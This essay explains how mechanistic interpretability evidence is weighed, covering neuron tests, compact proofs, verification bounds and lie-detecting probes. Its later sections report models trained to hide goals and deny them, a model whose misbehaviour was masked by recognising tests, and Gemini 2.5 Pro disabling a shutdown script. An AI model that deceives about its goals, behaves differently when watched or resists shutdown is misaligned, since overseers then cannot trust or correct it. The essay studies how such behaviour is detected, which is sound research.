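Suppose a researcher shows the neuron 3,000 random photographs without dogs, and it never fires strongly. If it fired strongly for one such photograph in 1,000, the chance of this result would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. The true rate is therefore probably lower, regardless of how the neurons in earlier layers work. But if the neuron fires strongly for one dogless photograph in a million, the researcher would miss this 99.7% of the time with the same test.

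The claim about eyes and a snout describes how the neuron works. Covering the eyes in a photograph could show that they matter, but not that the signal comes through the neurons labelled "eye", so a researcher also has to look at the weights and intervene on those neurons. The neurons' labels only have to be right for the photographs the claim covers. If the snout neuron also fires for teapot spouts, the explanation still holds for a collection without teapots. The researcher also doesn't need to know how the snout neuron detects snouts, so the regress of labels stops at that neuron.

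Unfamiliar images can cause trouble at any layer. If someone connects the network to an infrared camera, the colour-contrast neurons in the first layer will receive inputs unlike any in training, and an explanation that begins with eyes and snouts won't reveal the problem. For dogs in unusual poses, the edges and colours are much the same as in training, so tracing back to the parts of the head is probably enough. Knowing the mechanism helps a researcher choose which conditions to test, but the tests are still necessary because small weights that made no difference on familiar photographs may matter on new ones.

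No amount of this evidence can rule out that a detector sometimes responds to other things. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve detectors detect curves, but acknowledge that these "don't fully exclude the possibility of some rare secondary case" in which the neurons fire for something else. They conclude only that any such stimuli are rare or produce weaker activations.

### A bound on every input

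Algebra can sometimes show how a detector behaves on inputs that nobody has tried. For example, the invented car unit, ReLU(2·window + 2·wheel − 3), can't fire when wheel is 0 as long as its inputs stay between 0 and 1, because the sum inside the ReLU is then at most −1.

But suppose the unit also has 500 small inputs, half with weight 0.01 and half with weight −0.01. As before, these can add 2.5 in the worst case, which raises the total from −1 to 1.5, so the proof fails. If each small input were on half the time, independently of the others, their combined contribution would have a standard deviation of only about 0.11, and the unit would almost never fire without a wheel. But this conclusion assumes something about which inputs occur, and the purpose of a bound was to avoid such assumptions.

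Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove something about its behavior on all inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, identical except for their random seeds, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and no MLP layers. On average, the models get 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences right.

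The models do this with an attention head that gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 41 times as much as 37. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write 102 proof strategies, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy. These three show the main trade-off:

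| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the model works | About 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The model's division into separate paths, and the unimportance of order | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Nearly the whole explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence. The cubic proof saves most of that work by checking simpler sequences. For the sequence 5, 40, 12, 9, it keeps the maximum, 40, and the final 9, because the model makes its prediction at the last position. It then checks sequences that contain at most one other value, such as 5, 40, 5, 9 and 12, 40, 12, 9. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so a mixture of 5 and 12 can't harm the prediction more than the worse of the two alone. If the model is right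 on all the simpler sequences, it must also be right on the original.

The sub-cubic proof groups together all the numbers well below the maximum and assumes the worst about them, rather than checking every combination of three values. This makes the proof shorter but weakens the guarantee. Treating related quantities separately weakens it too. For example, *y* and −*y* always sum to 0. But if *y* can be anywhere from 0 to 1, their separate minimums are 0 and −1, so a proof that considers them one at a time can guarantee only that the sum is at least −1. Gross and colleagues knew from their explanation which parts of the model vary with which number, so they could keep related terms together. When they didn't, the guaranteed accuracy was only 35%.

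Understanding the model made the proofs shorter, and a more accurate explanation made their guarantees tighter. Some of the proofs treat the head's attention as a single simple pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. Among these proofs, the guarantee was generally tighter for models that fitted the pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore presents compact proofs as a general way to assess how accurate and simple a mechanistic explanation is.

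Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem with small terms that arises with the car unit. The attention pattern is the product of several matrices, and the main component of that product is about 620 times larger than the next. To shorten the proof further, they tried to simplify each matrix separately, keeping its main component and bounding what was left. The leftovers looked like noise. Without an account of how they combine, the proof had to cover the worst case, in which they reinforce one another as much as possible. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that researchers might have to settle for heuristic estimates of the typical case.

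Even the good bounds don't prove that something never happens. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers, although the average model gives about 13,000. The task is also unusually easy to specify, because everyone agrees on which of four numbers is largest. A proof that neuron 409 fires only for dog heads would need a mathematical definition of which possible images show dog heads, and nobody has one.

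### Can the proofs extend to larger models?

Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how researchers could instead build a proof from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary that uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The proof works forward one layer at a time, bounding how much the features' prediction can differ from the real activations.

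Much of the error comes from features sharing neurons. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −2, the neuron's activation is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. To reduce this error, the researchers trained a crosscoder for a small story-writing model with a penalty that favors having one feature dominate each neuron on each input. In one layer, keeping only the dominant features preserved 63% of the performance that the full set recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. The method gives informative bounds for single MLP layers, but the bounds for the whole model are still too loose to guarantee anything.

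Another option is to prove a result for only some inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. Such a proof is much stronger than testing a few altered copies, but it doesn't cover a different object in a different scene.

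Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, did something similar for dictionaries fitted to language models. In their example, someone checks requests for harmful intent by reading the most active features. These features concerned pathogens for a sentence about culturing a pathogen, but workplace culture after a slight paraphrase, so the person might approve the request.

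When one word of a sentence was replaced with a synonym, a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 kept roughly 11 of its 20 most active features, averaged over layers. It kept fewer than five after another language model rephrased the sentence. A sparse autoencoder for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 kept about 17 after the synonym replacement and 14 after the rephrasing. Some of these feature changes may accurately reflect changes in GPT-2's processing, since its next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym edits.

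Ladner and Althoff then computed guaranteed limits on how far a dictionary's reconstruction could be from the original activations for any mixture of synonyms. Retraining GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder to take these limits into account made them about 90% tighter. Even so, they could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the features already there. They also had to analyze each layer separately, because the verification software can't yet handle a whole language model.

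### Detecting deception

The differences between the four claims matter in practice for deception detectors. A company might use a detector to choose which of a model's actions a person should review, or it might cite the fact that the detector flagged nothing as evidence that the model has no hidden goal. The second use requires something much closer to a bound that holds for every input.

Most deception detectors are linear probes, which researchers usually train on examples of lies and honest answers. It's hard to test whether these probes work even on data similar to those examples, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes something else, and a model's beliefs are harder to check than whether a photograph contains a dog.

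Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may do so by reflex, much as an opossum plays dead, without trying to make Alice believe something false. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model believes, in which case its false statement is sincere. Many studies therefore look for statements that the model believes to be false, which requires knowing its beliefs but not its intentions.

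Probes also often fail on new kinds of lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of only 0.12 on one set of lies, in which the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that it does know. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher deception score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. At 0.12, the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

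The set also shows how a detector can succeed for the wrong reason. Of its 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, so a rule that checks only for such denials scores 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore tested detectors on 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They had built the detectors by comparing the model's activations when it plays deceptive and honest characters. At the model's middle layer, these detectors did no better on the identical replies than random directions can do. They were mainly responding to wording, just as a "wheel" detector might be responding to circles.

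One detector was built by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer. It separated the identical replies on two of the four models tested, and narrowly on a third. But none of the six detectors in one comparison caught at least half of the lies on any model when thresholds were set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset.

More varied training data can help a great deal. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes for Google's Gemma 3 models were fragile when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on text in several styles reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen.

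A more difficult test uses models trained to lie about themselves. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to have a hidden trait, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. The models' written reasoning gave evidence that they knew they were lying. The researchers scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. For the three detectors that read activations or output probabilities, the median fell from 0.81–0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.50–0.65 on these models. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs visible there.

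Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for an influential probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The probe had seemed to catch at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, but after correction it caught 73%.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with more flexible probes and 163,016 training transcripts of 28 kinds. In one test, the probes had to detect when an agent was secretly working on a second task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the strongest language model that read only the agent's actions, and took much less compute to run.

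They also tested seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, along with one of their own. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models, just over 0.80 for two, and 0.63 for the last. But reading the model's internals may not have been necessary, because asking a model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" did about as well, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

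Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model secretly promotes a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, but only to enterprise customers. When the model denied doing so to those customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies, with false alarms on 2% of honest answers. When the model gave the same denials to free-tier customers, the probe flagged only 2% of them. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in that setting. If so, the probe is working correctly, but the lack of a flag there doesn't show that the model is safe in other settings. More generally, a hidden trigger can be so rare that no test set contains it.

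Suppose a detector has 94% recall and a 2% false alarm rate, and 100 of 100,000 answers are lies. The detector flags 94 of the lies along with 1,998 honest answers, so only about one flagged answer in 22 is a lie. The flags could be very useful for deciding which answers to review, but they aren't enough to conclude that any one answer is a lie.

### Full understanding or a portfolio of evidence?

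Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods.

People who want assurance to rest on mechanistic understanding think the strong kind of claim is worth pursuing. Gross and colleagues present formal proof as one way to ensure that powerful systems are safe, and reverse engineering as a way to make the proofs short enough. The main argument for this approach is that tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently.

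Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once had similar ambitions. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but he doesn't think anything else will either. He compares such a guarantee to promising that a particular person will never betray you. He prefers a portfolio of imperfect methods, including probes that take little compute and could run whenever people use the model.

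Later that year, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a real safety goal. For example, the team had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to generalise better than ordinary probes because they were easier to interpret, but testing showed this was mostly false. The team still thinks sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody was looking for.

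The essay's main example is an alignment test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This supports the worry about relying on behaviour alone, but the researchers needed only one direction to address it and no account of the circuits that produce that direction.

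Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside a model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

One commenter on the essay objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if interpretability methods have to beat methods that never look inside the model, research will survive by scoring well rather than by producing understanding. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should pursue basic science, and points out that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one such task, researchers had to discover a goal that others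 had secretly trained into a model.

The case for a portfolio also depends on whether its methods fail on different inputs. Suppose a probe misses 10% of lies and a model that reads the written reasoning misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of lies get past both. If the second method misses every lie that the first one misses, 10% get past both, the same as with the probe alone. To tell which case is closer to the truth, researchers need lies that are hard for each method, and these are easier to construct if they know what a detector responds to. Tracing a detector back a layer or two could show this, although Al Zami and colleagues discovered their detectors' dependence on wording just by comparing identical sentences.
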